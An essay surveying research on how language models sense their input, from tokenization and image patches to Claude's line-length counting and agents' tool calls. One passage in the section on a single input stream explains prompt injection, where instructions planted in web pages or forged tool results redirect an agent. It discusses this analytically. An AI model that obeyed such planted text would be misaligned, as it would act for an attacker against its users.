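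Larger models can often spell out a token. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports that, given a few examples, Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of single tokens correctly and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.9%. In three of the four models, a probe could read a token's first letter from its vector more than 80% of the time, but it did worse on each later letter. In the layers above, probe accuracy rose sharply partway up, at a little under half the depth of Llama 3. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the upper layers reconstruct the spelling. This seems plausible, but the probes read the activations just before the model writes the letter, and near the last layer those activations already determine what it will write. High accuracy there shows that the model is about to write the right letter, but not that it could use the letter for another purpose, such as counting.

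Models can also work in the opposite direction, from letters to words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed models questions split into single characters, a format quite unlike their training text. On a set of easy science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell 3.5 points from 96.8%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell 35.8 points from 88.6%. The researchers compared the activations at each layer with the vectors of ordinary tokens. In Gemma's best layer, about 97% of the tokens that the normal tokenizer would have produced were among the closest matches.

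They then intervened. If *w* is the direction for a recovered word and *h* the residual stream vector at one of its characters, they replaced *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*,

which, for a *w* of length one, removes the word's component and leaves the rest. Accuracy fell substantially when they started this in the early layers and hardly at all when they started late. An early start also means removing the component at more layers, so the two conditions differ in size as well as timing. A further experiment supports the same conclusion, however: blocking attention between the characters of one word in the early layers reduced both word recovery and accuracy. The models do seem to rely on the words they rebuild. How many words they rebuild is a poor guide to how well they cope, though, since Qwen2.5-7B recovered fewer than Llama did and lost only 2.3 points.

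The original split into tokens still leaves some trace. "Probable" may reach a model as one token or as "prob" and "able", though the text is identical. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that the activations produced by such alternatives become more similar during training in every layer they tracked except the last, where the difference grows. Their model failed some programming problems with the usual split but solved them with another. The model is thus partly sensitive to a difference that no reader of the text could notice.

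It is less certain how far tokens explain mistakes about letters. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters on counting the characters in a word. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words that fit in one token to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens; with reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. But words with more tokens also tend to be longer, and length alone could make their characters harder to count. Random strings of the same lengths as the English words provide a better comparison. Across all the tasks, there were 25 significant differences between English and random input, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. Their unfamiliarity should have made them harder, but they break into shorter tokens, averaging about 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English.

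Rabe and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training two models of about 800 million parameters on the same text in the same order, and adding a summary of each token's spelling to its vector in one of them. The model with the spelling summaries counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other, and correctly named the letter at a given position 16.2% of the time, compared with 10.3%. Neither model could reverse a word. So the missing letters cause some of the errors, but a small model that receives the letters still makes most of them.

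A model can also supply the letters to itself by spelling out a word. In the forum discussion *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, a commenter told GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to write "strawberry" one letter per line and keep a running count. It reached the correct total of three, but put the label for the first *r* next to the *a*. Each letter written this way is a separate token, so the model's own effect mark provides a perception mark that the user's message did not contain.

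### Images as patches

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. Typically, software scales the image to a size the model can take and divides it into small square patches. A vision encoder, a network that developers usually train separately, turns the patches into vectors. Another component converts these into visual tokens, which are vectors of the kind the language model uses for text tokens. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, note that in most current models the visual tokens come before the user's question. Since each position can draw only on earlier ones, the question cannot influence what the visual tokens contain.

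Scaling an image down permanently discards detail, which makes it much closer to the tick's receptor than tokenization is. Suppose a user submits a screenshot of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and the software shrinks it to 512 by 512, so that each 4 × 4 block of pixels becomes one. A printed letter 12 pixels tall is now 3 pixels tall, and an *e* and a *c* may look the same. No later layer can recover the letter from the shrunken image, though the model may guess it from the rest of the word. An agent with a tool for cropping and enlarging can read the letter from the original screenshot.

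Dividing the image into patches need not lose any more information. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used images of 512 by 512 pixels, which two open-weight models divided into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. Each patch is 16 pixels square and has three colour values per pixel, or 768 numbers in all. One model's encoder represents each patch with a vector of 1,024 numbers and the other's uses 1,152. Both vectors have room for every pixel value, so what is lost depends on what the encoder learned to keep.

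To measure this, Zhang and colleagues drew grids of coloured cells and trained a probe to read each cell's colour from the encoder's output. In a 64-by-64 grid, each patch covers four cells, which with three possible colours contain 4 × log₂3 ≈ 6.3 bits of information, a tiny amount for a vector of that size. Yet the probe identified only 69% of the cells with InternVL3.5-8B's encoder and 55% with Qwen3-VL-8B's, where guessing would score 33%. Each cell was 8 pixels wide, large enough for a person to see on a magnified screen. The encoders seem to have blurred or dropped the detail, although a more powerful probe might have found more of it. At other grid sizes, cells well inside a patch were easier to read than cells cut by a patch boundary. The patches resemble the grids Uexküll used for his pictures of a fly's view, because both affect which details get through.

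Vision encoders lose some differences between images. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites work on "CLIP-blind pairs", images that look different to people but that CLIP encodes identically. CLIP is a widely used encoder trained to match images with captions. Even a very good language model cannot tell the two images apart if it relies on such an encoder.

### What a vision model registers and what it reports

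Although the encoders do very well on coarser grids, the full models still fail. The probes read every cell of a 32-by-32 grid correctly for both open-weight models. But when Zhang and colleagues asked the complete Qwen3-VL-8B to write out a 12-by-12 grid as numbers, it got 35% of the cells right, barely better than guessing. Commercial models from the same period did better but failed just as abruptly. GPT-5-mini transcribed 97% of 6-by-6 grids perfectly but no 9-by-9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash transcribed 97% of 9-by-9 grids perfectly but no 20-by-20 grids. Newer models have since replaced both.

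Zhang and colleagues call the gap "digital agnosia", after a neurological condition in which people can sense things but not recognise them. The comparison between probe and model is not quite even, because the probe was trained on grids and the model was not. The task also requires a long, orderly answer. The open-weight models made more errors further right and further down the grid, following the order in which they wrote the answer, so part of the failure may come from losing track of the position in the grid.

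*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two gaps to locate the error when a model miscounts black stones on a board. The vision gap is |*N*_H − *N*_G|, where *N*_H is the number a probe finds in the visual tokens and *N*_G is the true number. The language gap is |*N*_H − *N*_P|, where *N*_P is the number in the model's answer. If the board has 40 stones, the probe finds 40 and the model answers 36, the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 4.

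Veikherman and colleagues applied a similar division to ordinary photographs. They asked two models of about 7 billion parameters for the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. Their probe converts each visual token into a ranking of words. For a red traffic light, for example, it checks whether "red" outranks the other colours in the part of the image that shows the light. The probe found evidence for the right answer in an estimated 84.4% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6 and 70.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL.

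A probe can find evidence that isn't there, so they also derived a lower bound. If *m* is the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and *m*₋ is the same share after the researchers make the evidence harder to detect, for instance by blurring the object, then the true share of errors with unused evidence is at least

1 − *m*/*m*₋.

A probe that still detects evidence in the degraded images has a low *m*₋, which lowers the bound. This assumes that the probe fails to detect evidence in the degraded images no more often than it would if the evidence were truly absent. The bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%, so most of the errors seem to arise after the encoder, at least for these questions and these fairly small models.

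*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering the image hardly affected a model's output. Probes on the encoders of six models could tell the altered images from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy. The paper calculates the gap as the probe's accuracy minus the share of answers that changed, and reports gaps of 0.66 to 0.71. But a probe that had learned nothing would still score about 50% by guessing, so these figures overstate the gap.

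It is also unclear whether a model could have used the evidence a probe finds. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) found that the middle layers of three vision-language models encode answers that the models do not give. It tested this mainly by patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Patching whole layers did not change the answers as expected if the encoding were driving them, and the only causal pathway found was a single attention head in one model. The paper allows that finer-grained patching might reveal more. Veikherman and colleagues had a more encouraging result. Increasing the model's attention to the relevant object corrected errors at twice the rate when the probe had found evidence as when it had not. Perhaps the information is available at the object's position, but in a form or place that patching a whole layer does not isolate.

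In the functional sense, a model's Umwelt would not include a colour that the encoder registers but that never influences any output. It is difficult to show that a colour never does, however, because a detail that makes no difference to one question may decide the answer to another. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* describes models that leave out safety-critical signals when an instruction directs them to something else, though they can report the same signals otherwise. Sminchisescu (2026), who uses the word "Umwelt" for differences between perceivers, warns in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* that a fluent description of a scene may rest on partial evidence and on what such scenes usually contain. A model's report can therefore understate or overstate what it has registered, so researchers need to vary the image and the question as well as examine the model's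 internals.

### States of the world that text cannot separate

The limits of a channel can be stated exactly. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, considers a set of world states, each of which makes some texts more likely than others. Two states *w*₁ and *w*₂ are linguistically equivalent if

*P*₁(*t* | *c*) = *P*₂(*t* | *c*) for every context *c* and every token *t*,

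where *P*₁ gives the probability that *t* comes next after *c* when the world is in state *w*₁, and *P*₂ does the same for *w*₂. In other words, no text of any kind could help anyone tell which state is the actual one. The definition sorts all the states into classes, and a system that receives only text cannot distinguish states within a class.

This condition is demanding, because two kitchens that differ only in the colour of a mug are equivalent only if the colour makes no difference to anything anyone might write. If the owner would answer "blue" when asked about one mug and "green" about the other, the kitchens are not equivalent, even if nobody has asked. Dalla Riva adds that an agent with a body and other senses may distinguish states that text cannot. The same reasoning applies to images. A photograph shows the difference between the two kitchens, but two screenshots that differ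 only in fine print may become equivalent once they are resized.

A model may also merge states that text could separate, because keeping them apart would have done little to improve its predictions in training. Dalla Riva proves that merging two states does not increase prediction loss if they lead to the same next-token probabilities in the contexts that occur in training. Otherwise the loss increases by an amount that one can calculate. Suppose two states are equally likely, and that after some question the next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other, and "no" otherwise. A model that separates the states has an average loss of 0.47 bits on that token. A model that merges them can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit, so merging adds 0.53 bits. If the question accounts for only one in ten thousand predictions, merging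 adds about 0.00005 bits to the average loss over all predictions, and any pressure towards a simpler model will tend to remove such a distinction first.

The theorem describes the best possible predictor, which actual training may not produce, and Dalla Riva's experiments use very small transformers and translations of three books. The theorem still helps explain why good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance in use. A user's task may depend on a distinction that hardly ever helped predict the training text.

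### One stream for every source

Warmth and smell excite different receptor cells with different connections, which helps an animal's nervous system distinguish where signals come from. In a typical language model, the user's message, the developer's instructions, web pages, program output and written descriptions of the model's tools all arrive as tokens in one sequence. Visual tokens join the same sequence. A tool that reads a thermometer adds a few digits to the text, and the same digits could have come from a novel. The tool therefore does not give the model a sense of temperature like the tick's.

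The markers developers insert to show where each message begins and ends are also tokens. An example in the *tiktoken* documentation adds two such markers to GPT-4's vocabulary as numbers 100264 and 100265, in the same numbering as pieces of ordinary words. The model therefore has to infer a passage's source from the markers, the position and the wording. If someone forges a tool result that matches a genuine one token for token, in the same place in the same text, the model computes the same probabilities for what comes next, so it has no way to detect the forgery.

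A more common problem is a web page that contains a sentence phrased like a user's request. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing instructions in material that an agent is likely to read. The markers around this material normally differ from those around a real request, so the model receives information about the source but uses it badly. An experiment in Uexküll's manner could separate the effect of the markers from that of the wording. Researchers would put the same sentence in a user's message and in a web page, train a probe to read the source from the model's activations, and then swap the markers while keeping the wording. If both the probe's reading and the agent's behaviour followed the wording, the model would be identifying the speaker mainly by style.

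## How one language model senses the length of a line

Language models learn from many texts with lines of limited width, such as emails, source code and court rulings. A person typing such a text can see when a line is nearly full, but a model has to infer this from tokens. Many models still put line breaks in the right places. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this. Their account is probably the closest anyone has come to reconstructing something a language model perceives, in the functional sense, from input to output.

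### Working out where a line ends

The researchers removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths *k* from 15 to 150 characters, breaking each line at the last word boundary that kept it within *k*. The model was never given *k* and had to infer it from earlier lines. By the third line, it predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

One of their samples is the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters, and adding a space and "fathers" would have made 42. The second line has exactly 40. Someone who knows the wrapping rule can conclude that the width is 40 or 41.

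The third line begins "a new nation, conceived in Liberty," which is 35 characters and leaves 5 of the 40. The next word, "and", needs 4 with its space, so it fits and leaves 1. "Dedicated" needs 10 with its space, so the line has to break. The decision depends on the characters so far, the line width, the characters left and the length of the next word, which the model has to predict because it isn't there yet.

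Many of the experiments use another text, wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line stops after 42 characters, at the word "called". The likely continuation is "aluminum" and a full stop, which needs 10 characters including the space before it. Only 8 are left, so a line break should come first.

### A curve for the character count

Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features to find the parts involved. A separate network had learned this dictionary by rewriting Claude's activations as combinations of a few features. Ten of the features each respond to a range of the character count. Two that were active on "called" respond at roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. Neighbouring ranges overlap, and the ranges widen as the count rises.

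The researchers also described the count without using the dictionary. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream after an early layer. They then looked for the directions in which these 150 averages differ most. Six directions account for 95% of the variance. In this six-dimensional subspace, the averages lie along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. Each additional character is a small step along the curve. The ten features are spaced along it, and combining the two or three active at any point reproduces the curve quite closely.

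A linear probe on the early activations accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the true character counts (*R*² = 0.985). A different probe, which picks one of the 150 possible counts, has a root mean squared error of 5 characters. The two probes are about equally precise, since counts spread evenly from 1 to 150 would have a standard deviation of about 43, and 43 × √(1 − 0.985) ≈ 5. Many English words are five characters long, so this early count is too rough to settle close cases, but it becomes more precise over the next few layers.

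The model estimates the character count rather than adding up letters. Each token's learned vector contains some information about the token's length, and several attention heads combine these lengths. A head is one of the parallel units in an attention component; it compares the current position with earlier ones and copies information from those that match best. For the first few tokens of a line, each of these heads attends to the preceding newline, the token that marks a line break, and then it spreads its attention over recent tokens. The result is roughly the number of tokens since the newline multiplied by an average length of about four characters, adjusted if the tokens are unusually long or short. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

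### Comparing the count with the width

Separate features, active on the newline tokens, represent the width of earlier lines. The model detects that a line is almost full by comparing this width with the current count, using what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads.

An attention head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix and the vector at an earlier position by another. The dot product of the two results determines how strongly the head attends to the earlier position. If the model stored the count and the width as distances along a straight line, this product would simply keep growing with the count, and nothing would mark the end of the line. A curve allows a better method, because the matrices can rotate it. As a simplified case, suppose the count *i* lies on a circle at (cos *ωi*, sin *ωi*) and the width *k* at (cos *ωk*, sin *ωk*), where *ω* is the angle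 per character. If the head turns the count forward by the angle for *ε* characters, the dot product is

cos(*ω*(*k* − *i* − *ε*)).

Within one turn of the circle, this is largest when exactly *ε* characters are left, whatever the width. The curve in Claude is more complicated than a circle, but the model's boundary heads also twist the count so that it lines up with a slightly larger width, and they attend strongly to the newline when the two match.

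One such head would not be enough, since the first one the researchers examined gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. The model uses about three boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs separates distances that the output of any one head would not.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat plane can easily separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a plane on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, the plane ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors occurred because the next word is not fully predictable. In the "aluminum" text, the most influential feature becomes active when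 the next word would overrun the line. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum".

When the model writes the text itself, this mechanism forms a small functional cycle, because the newline the model produces resets the count to zero. The model still needs the old line in its input to infer the width.

### Which experiments test causation

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace from the activations at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no comparable effect. The model therefore seems to need this subspace specifically for line breaks. A general drop in performance would have been weaker evidence that it uses the count.

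They also replaced one count with another. At the end of the "aluminum" text, where the true count is 42, they changed the activation *h* to

*h* − *μ*₄₂ + *μ*_c,

where *μ*_c is the average activation over all tokens with count *c*. They did this in three neighbouring early layers for the last two words, keeping the two counts consistent with each other. The continuation needs 10 of the 50 characters, so it should fit when *c* is 40 or less. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The researchers repeated both experiments on the subspace for characters left, again with the expected effects.

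The evidence for other steps is less direct. The rotation by the boundary heads is visible in the model's weights and correctly predicts where those heads attend. The flat plane at the end describes the activations well, but the researchers report no experiment that moves an activation across it.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the counting heads by looking for text that would disrupt their counting. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend instead to the characters @@ in a git diff, a listing of changes to program files, where @@ can mark a sensible place to start counting. The researchers inserted @@ into the "aluminum" text, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. The researchers compare this to visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer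 figure, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer.

They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most pairs moderately changed the probability of a newline, originally 0.79, and left it as the most likely token. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those occur in code, such as >> and }}. Pairs that drew more attention away from the usual places tended to disrupt the prediction more. The illusion also occurred when the researchers asked the model which of two lines was shorter. If a line contained @@, the model's answers were consistent with measuring that line from @@ onwards.

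These insertions show that particular characters cause the errors. The claim that the errors come from the counting heads is an inference from the correlation across pairs and from the fact that the researchers chose @@ by studying those heads. A direct test would be to leave @@ in the text, restore the heads' original attention pattern, and see whether the line break returns.

### The comparison with place cells

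Gurnee and colleagues liken the ten count features to place cells, neurons in an animal's hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a certain part of its enclosure. Like place cells, the features cover a range of positions with overlapping responses. Their ranges widen at higher counts, much as animals and humans perceive larger numbers less precisely. The features that detect the end of a line resemble boundary cells, which fire when a wall is at a particular distance and direction from the animal.

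The comparison to place cells describes well how the features respond. But a place cell is a physical neuron, while a feature is a direction found by an algorithm, and a different algorithm might have divided the same curve in other places. The researchers partly answer this concern by showing that dictionaries of several sizes divide the curve in much the same way.

It's less clear whether the features adapt as place cells do. According to *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025), the cells' responses can rearrange completely when an animal moves to another enclosure. Lengthening the enclosure can also lengthen the area in which a cell fires. An added wall can give a cell a second firing area, as far from the new wall as the first is from the old one.

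Each of these findings suggests an experiment on a model. If count features behaved like place cells, a feature that responds from 35 to 55 characters in narrow text would respond over a longer stretch in wide text. Gurnee and colleagues found a hint of something similar. Of three features that respond at about 20 to 45 characters, one is active at all widths, another responds more strongly in wide lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of a line. The @@ illusion resembles the added wall, since it gives the model a second point to measure from. Recording the ten features after @@ would show whether they restart their sequence.

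### Looking for the curve in open models

Anthropic has not published the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers have had to look for the same mechanism in other models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and examined several families of models with public weights.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe *R*² for the count | Layer of the best probe | Variance in the first three components |
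|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

The better models have an ordered curve like Claude's, but it mostly fits in three dimensions instead of six, and the count is never clearest in the first two layers. GPT-2 is weak at every size, and its largest version does far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training text matters more than model size. This is plausible, since counting characters would do little to improve a model's predictions during training if the text was rarely wrapped, but they did not test it by retraining a model on different text.

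Their figures also show that a model can contain the count without using it well. The probe works slightly better on Pythia-160m (*R*² = 0.744) than on Pythia-410m (*R*² = 0.724), yet the smaller model gets only 36.1% of line breaks right.

The web version of the study, from the researchers' company T-Tech, reports that the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, close to the 150-character length of the lines in the test. When averages change smoothly over a range, plotting their main directions of variation often produces waves fitted to that range, so the turn may come from the analysis and not the model. Repeating the test with 100-character lines would help to settle this.

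Sinii and Balagansky describe their probe results as correlational. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a causal test in Llama-3.1-8B. Three components account for 96.8% of the variance in the model's average activations for each count. Removing them sharply increased the model's line-breaking error, but removing three random dimensions did not.

They then trained the model to bring its count closer to an ideal helix, without correcting its output. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. This is good evidence that the helix plays some role in the behaviour. But when they copied the cleaned-up helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The training must have changed something else that matters, so the helix is at best part of the explanation.

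Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a closer match to Claude's boundary heads in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model for sentences of a set number of words and identified three heads that track how much of the sentence is left. They also gave it random strings of equal length, and it learned to produce more strings of that length. When they replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with ones from shorter strings, the model ended the next string at about the shorter length.

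In these heads, the target length and the current position lie on two curves that line up where the numbers match, as in Claude. The heads are also active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. The model is from a different company, but two of the three researchers had worked on the Claude study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

Other quantities do not always have such a curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked at bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They found clean one-dimensional structures for brackets and table columns, but no coherent curve in any of the models for the size of numbers, measured by powers of ten, even though a probe could partly predict the size.

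The bracket result is weaker than it looks. In one of the Gemma models, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 differs clearly, so a large part of the structure may only separate "inside brackets" from "outside". The bracket probe also scored at least 99% on its training data but only 53% to 57% on new data. Bassi and Tomar intervened on the activations, but they measured the effect on their probes, not on what the models wrote. Their study therefore shows where the information is concentrated, but not whether the models use it.

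A model may not use a curve in its activations for a task, even when the curve is clear. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B which of two numbers was larger. The model's activations for numbers are curved, but the researchers could change its answer by altering a single straight direction for each number. The model adds the two directions together, and a small group of neurons then compares them. The researchers showed that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but did not rule out other routes to it.

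This result also limits the Claude study's argument that a model needs a curve because an attention head cannot detect a match using a straight line. The argument holds for comparisons made inside an attention head, but Qwen makes its comparison afterwards, in its feed-forward layers. A model could in principle detect the end of a line that way too.

### What the reconstruction required

Gurnee and colleagues could calculate the right answer, which will be possible in few studies of a model's perception. The character count, line width and space left are exact numbers at every token, and a short program can generate as many examples as needed. This allowed them to average activations by count, train probes, and predict which substitutions should change the output.

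The task also suited the model, since wrapped text is common in training data. The researchers think the mechanism was unusually clear because Claude performs the task so well. They recommend studying tasks that come naturally to a model over those that interest people for theoretical reasons. GPT-2's results suggest that different tasks come naturally to different models, so a task that is useful for studying one model may reveal little about another.

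The mechanism was hard to find even though the researchers knew which variable to look for. They first tried probes and interventions without the dictionary and made little progress. They had not thought to separate line width from character count, did not expect to find the width only on newline tokens, and began by looking for straight lines. With the dictionary, they found the right places to look, but they still saw dozens of features that all seemed to be vaguely about newlines. They could tell these features apart only after measuring each one on text they had wrapped themselves. Sinii and Balagansky had the same difficulty with automatically generated descriptions of features in open models, which often sounded reasonable but missed the features' role in counting.

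Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time and would be hard to apply to concepts that cannot be laid out along a known scale. They also did not establish how Claude combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, how it allows for uncertainty in its count, or what it does when the next word consists of more than one token.

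## What the model can do through text and tool calls

Producing tokens is the only thing a language model does directly. When Claude ends a line, the newline it writes changes only its own text, but an agent's file edits and clicks on web pages also begin as tokens. The surrounding software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so identical runs can lead to different actions. If the first token of a deletion tool's name has a probability of 0.01, about one in a hundred identical runs will start to write a call to that tool.

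Developers call the software around an agent's model its harness. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*, the harness builds the prompt, processes the model's answers, calls external tools and tracks the state of the task. A string of tokens that deletes a file under one harness may do nothing under another. An agent's action space, the set of its outputs that have effects, therefore depends on the harness as well as the weights.

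### One functional cycle of an agent

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool call as typically a snippet of JSON, a common notation for structured data. Before the model can write a suitable call, the harness has to put a tool schema in its input. The schema describes the tools the model may call and the arguments they take. In the invented log below, an agent corrects a library's closing time.

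| Step | Event | Text involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness puts the tool schema in the input | `read_file(path)` returns the text of a file; `replace_text(path, old, new)` returns "ok" or an error |
| 2 | The harness adds the user's request | Change the closing time in hours.txt to 18:00 |
| 3 | The model writes a call | `{"tool": "read_file", "path": "hours.txt"}` |
| 4 | The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the input | Open 9:00 to 17:00 |
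| 5 | The model writes another call | `{"tool": "replace_text", "path": "hours.txt", "old": "17:00", "new": "18:00"}` |
| 6 | The harness edits the file and adds the result to the input | ok |
| 7 | The model writes text that contains no call, and the loop ends | A sentence telling the user that the time has changed |

Steps 3 and 4 make up one functional cycle, and steps 5 and 6 another. The first call adds the file's contents to the input, which makes the second call possible. The file partly determines the order of the cycles, as the mammal's body does for the tick, because the model cannot reliably name the text to replace until it has seen how the time is written in the file.

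The edit removes "17:00" from the file, but the result of step 4 remains in the model's input. To give the current closing time correctly, the model has to infer that the edit came later and made that result out of date.

Anthropic's documentation describes two ways to carry out a tool call. When the developer's software runs the tool, Claude's response stops with the reason "tool_use", and the software sends back the result. With the web fetch tool, Anthropic's servers usually retrieve the page and insert its text into the conversation. The tool does not support websites that JavaScript renders dynamically, so a person using a browser may see text that the model doesn't receive from the same address. In newer versions of the tool, Claude can also write code that filters a page before the text enters its context, so the model's own action determines which parts of the page it will not perceive.

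### Effects that do not return

Researchers who study agents usually separate what the agent does from what it observes and from the state of its environment. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, write one step as

(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁) ~ *P*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the environment at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the agent's action, and *P* gives the probability of each combination of next state and observation. The agent chooses its action from the history

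*h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

which contains observations and actions but no states. For the edit in step 5 of the log, the state includes the whole file and everything else on the computer, while the observation is the word "ok".

An action can change the state without producing an informative observation. In Long and colleagues' example, an agent deletes report.txt and the command returns nothing useful. The agent can still discover the effect through a later tool call, because trying to read the file returns an error.

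The agent cannot observe other effects, whatever it does. Suppose the library's website emails its subscribers whenever hours.txt changes, and the agent can read and edit files but has no access to email. The edit returns "ok" whether or not the emails go out. More generally, an agent cannot distinguish two states if, for every sequence of calls it can make, each possible series of observations has the same probability starting from either state. This resembles Dalla Riva's definition of states that no text can separate, except that it depends on the agent's tools. A tool for reading the mailbox would let the agent tell whether the emails had gone out, and so would a subscriber's reply pasted into the conversation.

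An agent can also receive a wrong observation when the environment's state is correct. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on 382 professional tasks, such as emergency triage and hotel pricing, with a second language model simulating the environment and writing the tool results. Agents completed an average of 67.5% of the tasks under normal conditions, 62.6% when some calls returned visible errors such as timeouts, and 53.4% when some results were incomplete or out of date with no error shown. In this last condition, repeating the call would have returned the correct data.

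Hu and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the lack of an error signal, which seems right. But that drop combines two kinds of failure. A missing field can be visible in the result, and an agent that ignores it has overlooked something in its input. A list cut to its first two items may look exactly like a complete list of two, and the agent can then recover only by checking results that look correct.

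### Learning about effectors by reading

The model receives the tool schema through the same channel as the user's request, as a written description of what it can do. Sander and colleagues note that a description in the prompt is often enough for a model to use a new tool. In an example from Willison's *Claude API* (2025), adding one entry to a request's list of tools lets Claude fetch web pages. Training provides the general skill of writing calls, which the model can apply to tools it has never encountered.

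No animal learns about its legs or mouthparts in this way. A person may learn about a machine from a manual, but can usually also look at the machine and try its controls. Before its first call, a model has only the description and whatever it learned in training about similar tools. The description may list a tool that the developer has disconnected, or leave out a side effect such as the library's emails.

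An experimenter could swap the descriptions of two tools and leave the programs unchanged. The model's first call should match the descriptions. If it then starts choosing tools by the results of earlier calls, it has learned something about its effectors by using them. If it keeps choosing by the descriptions, its account of what it can do comes mainly from text.

The psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance helps to separate a tool from its description. An affordance is what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A knee-high surface affords sitting to an adult but not to a baby, because the affordance depends on the animal's body as well as the surface. This is close to Uexküll's "sitting tone", but Gibson thought an affordance exists whether or not the animal notices or needs it, while Uexküll's tones belong to the animal's own world and change with its needs. For an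 agent, the affordance is what a tool call would actually do, and the tool's schema is a description of it that may be wrong. A web form affords submission to any agent whose tools can press the button, even if it has no instructions about forms. Uexküll's tone corresponds better to how the model treats the form, which researchers would have to find out from the model's behaviour and activations.

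### Which tool the model chooses

Suppose a schema lists 15 tools and a user asks about the weather. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, could often make a model call some other tool by changing one activation just before it began to write. For each tool, they took two or three requests that needed it and averaged the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. They call this average a tool vector. To move the model from tool *a* to tool *b*, they replaced the residual stream vector *h* at that token with

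*h* + *α*(*v*_b − *v*_a),

where *v*_a and *v*_b are the two tool vectors and *α* sets the strength of the change. The model wrote the rest of its answer without further interference.

The main experiment tested all 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools on eight open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The change switched 56% to 78% of calls to the target tool, depending on the model. Without it, at most 1% of calls named the target, and random changes of the same size switched at most three pairs.

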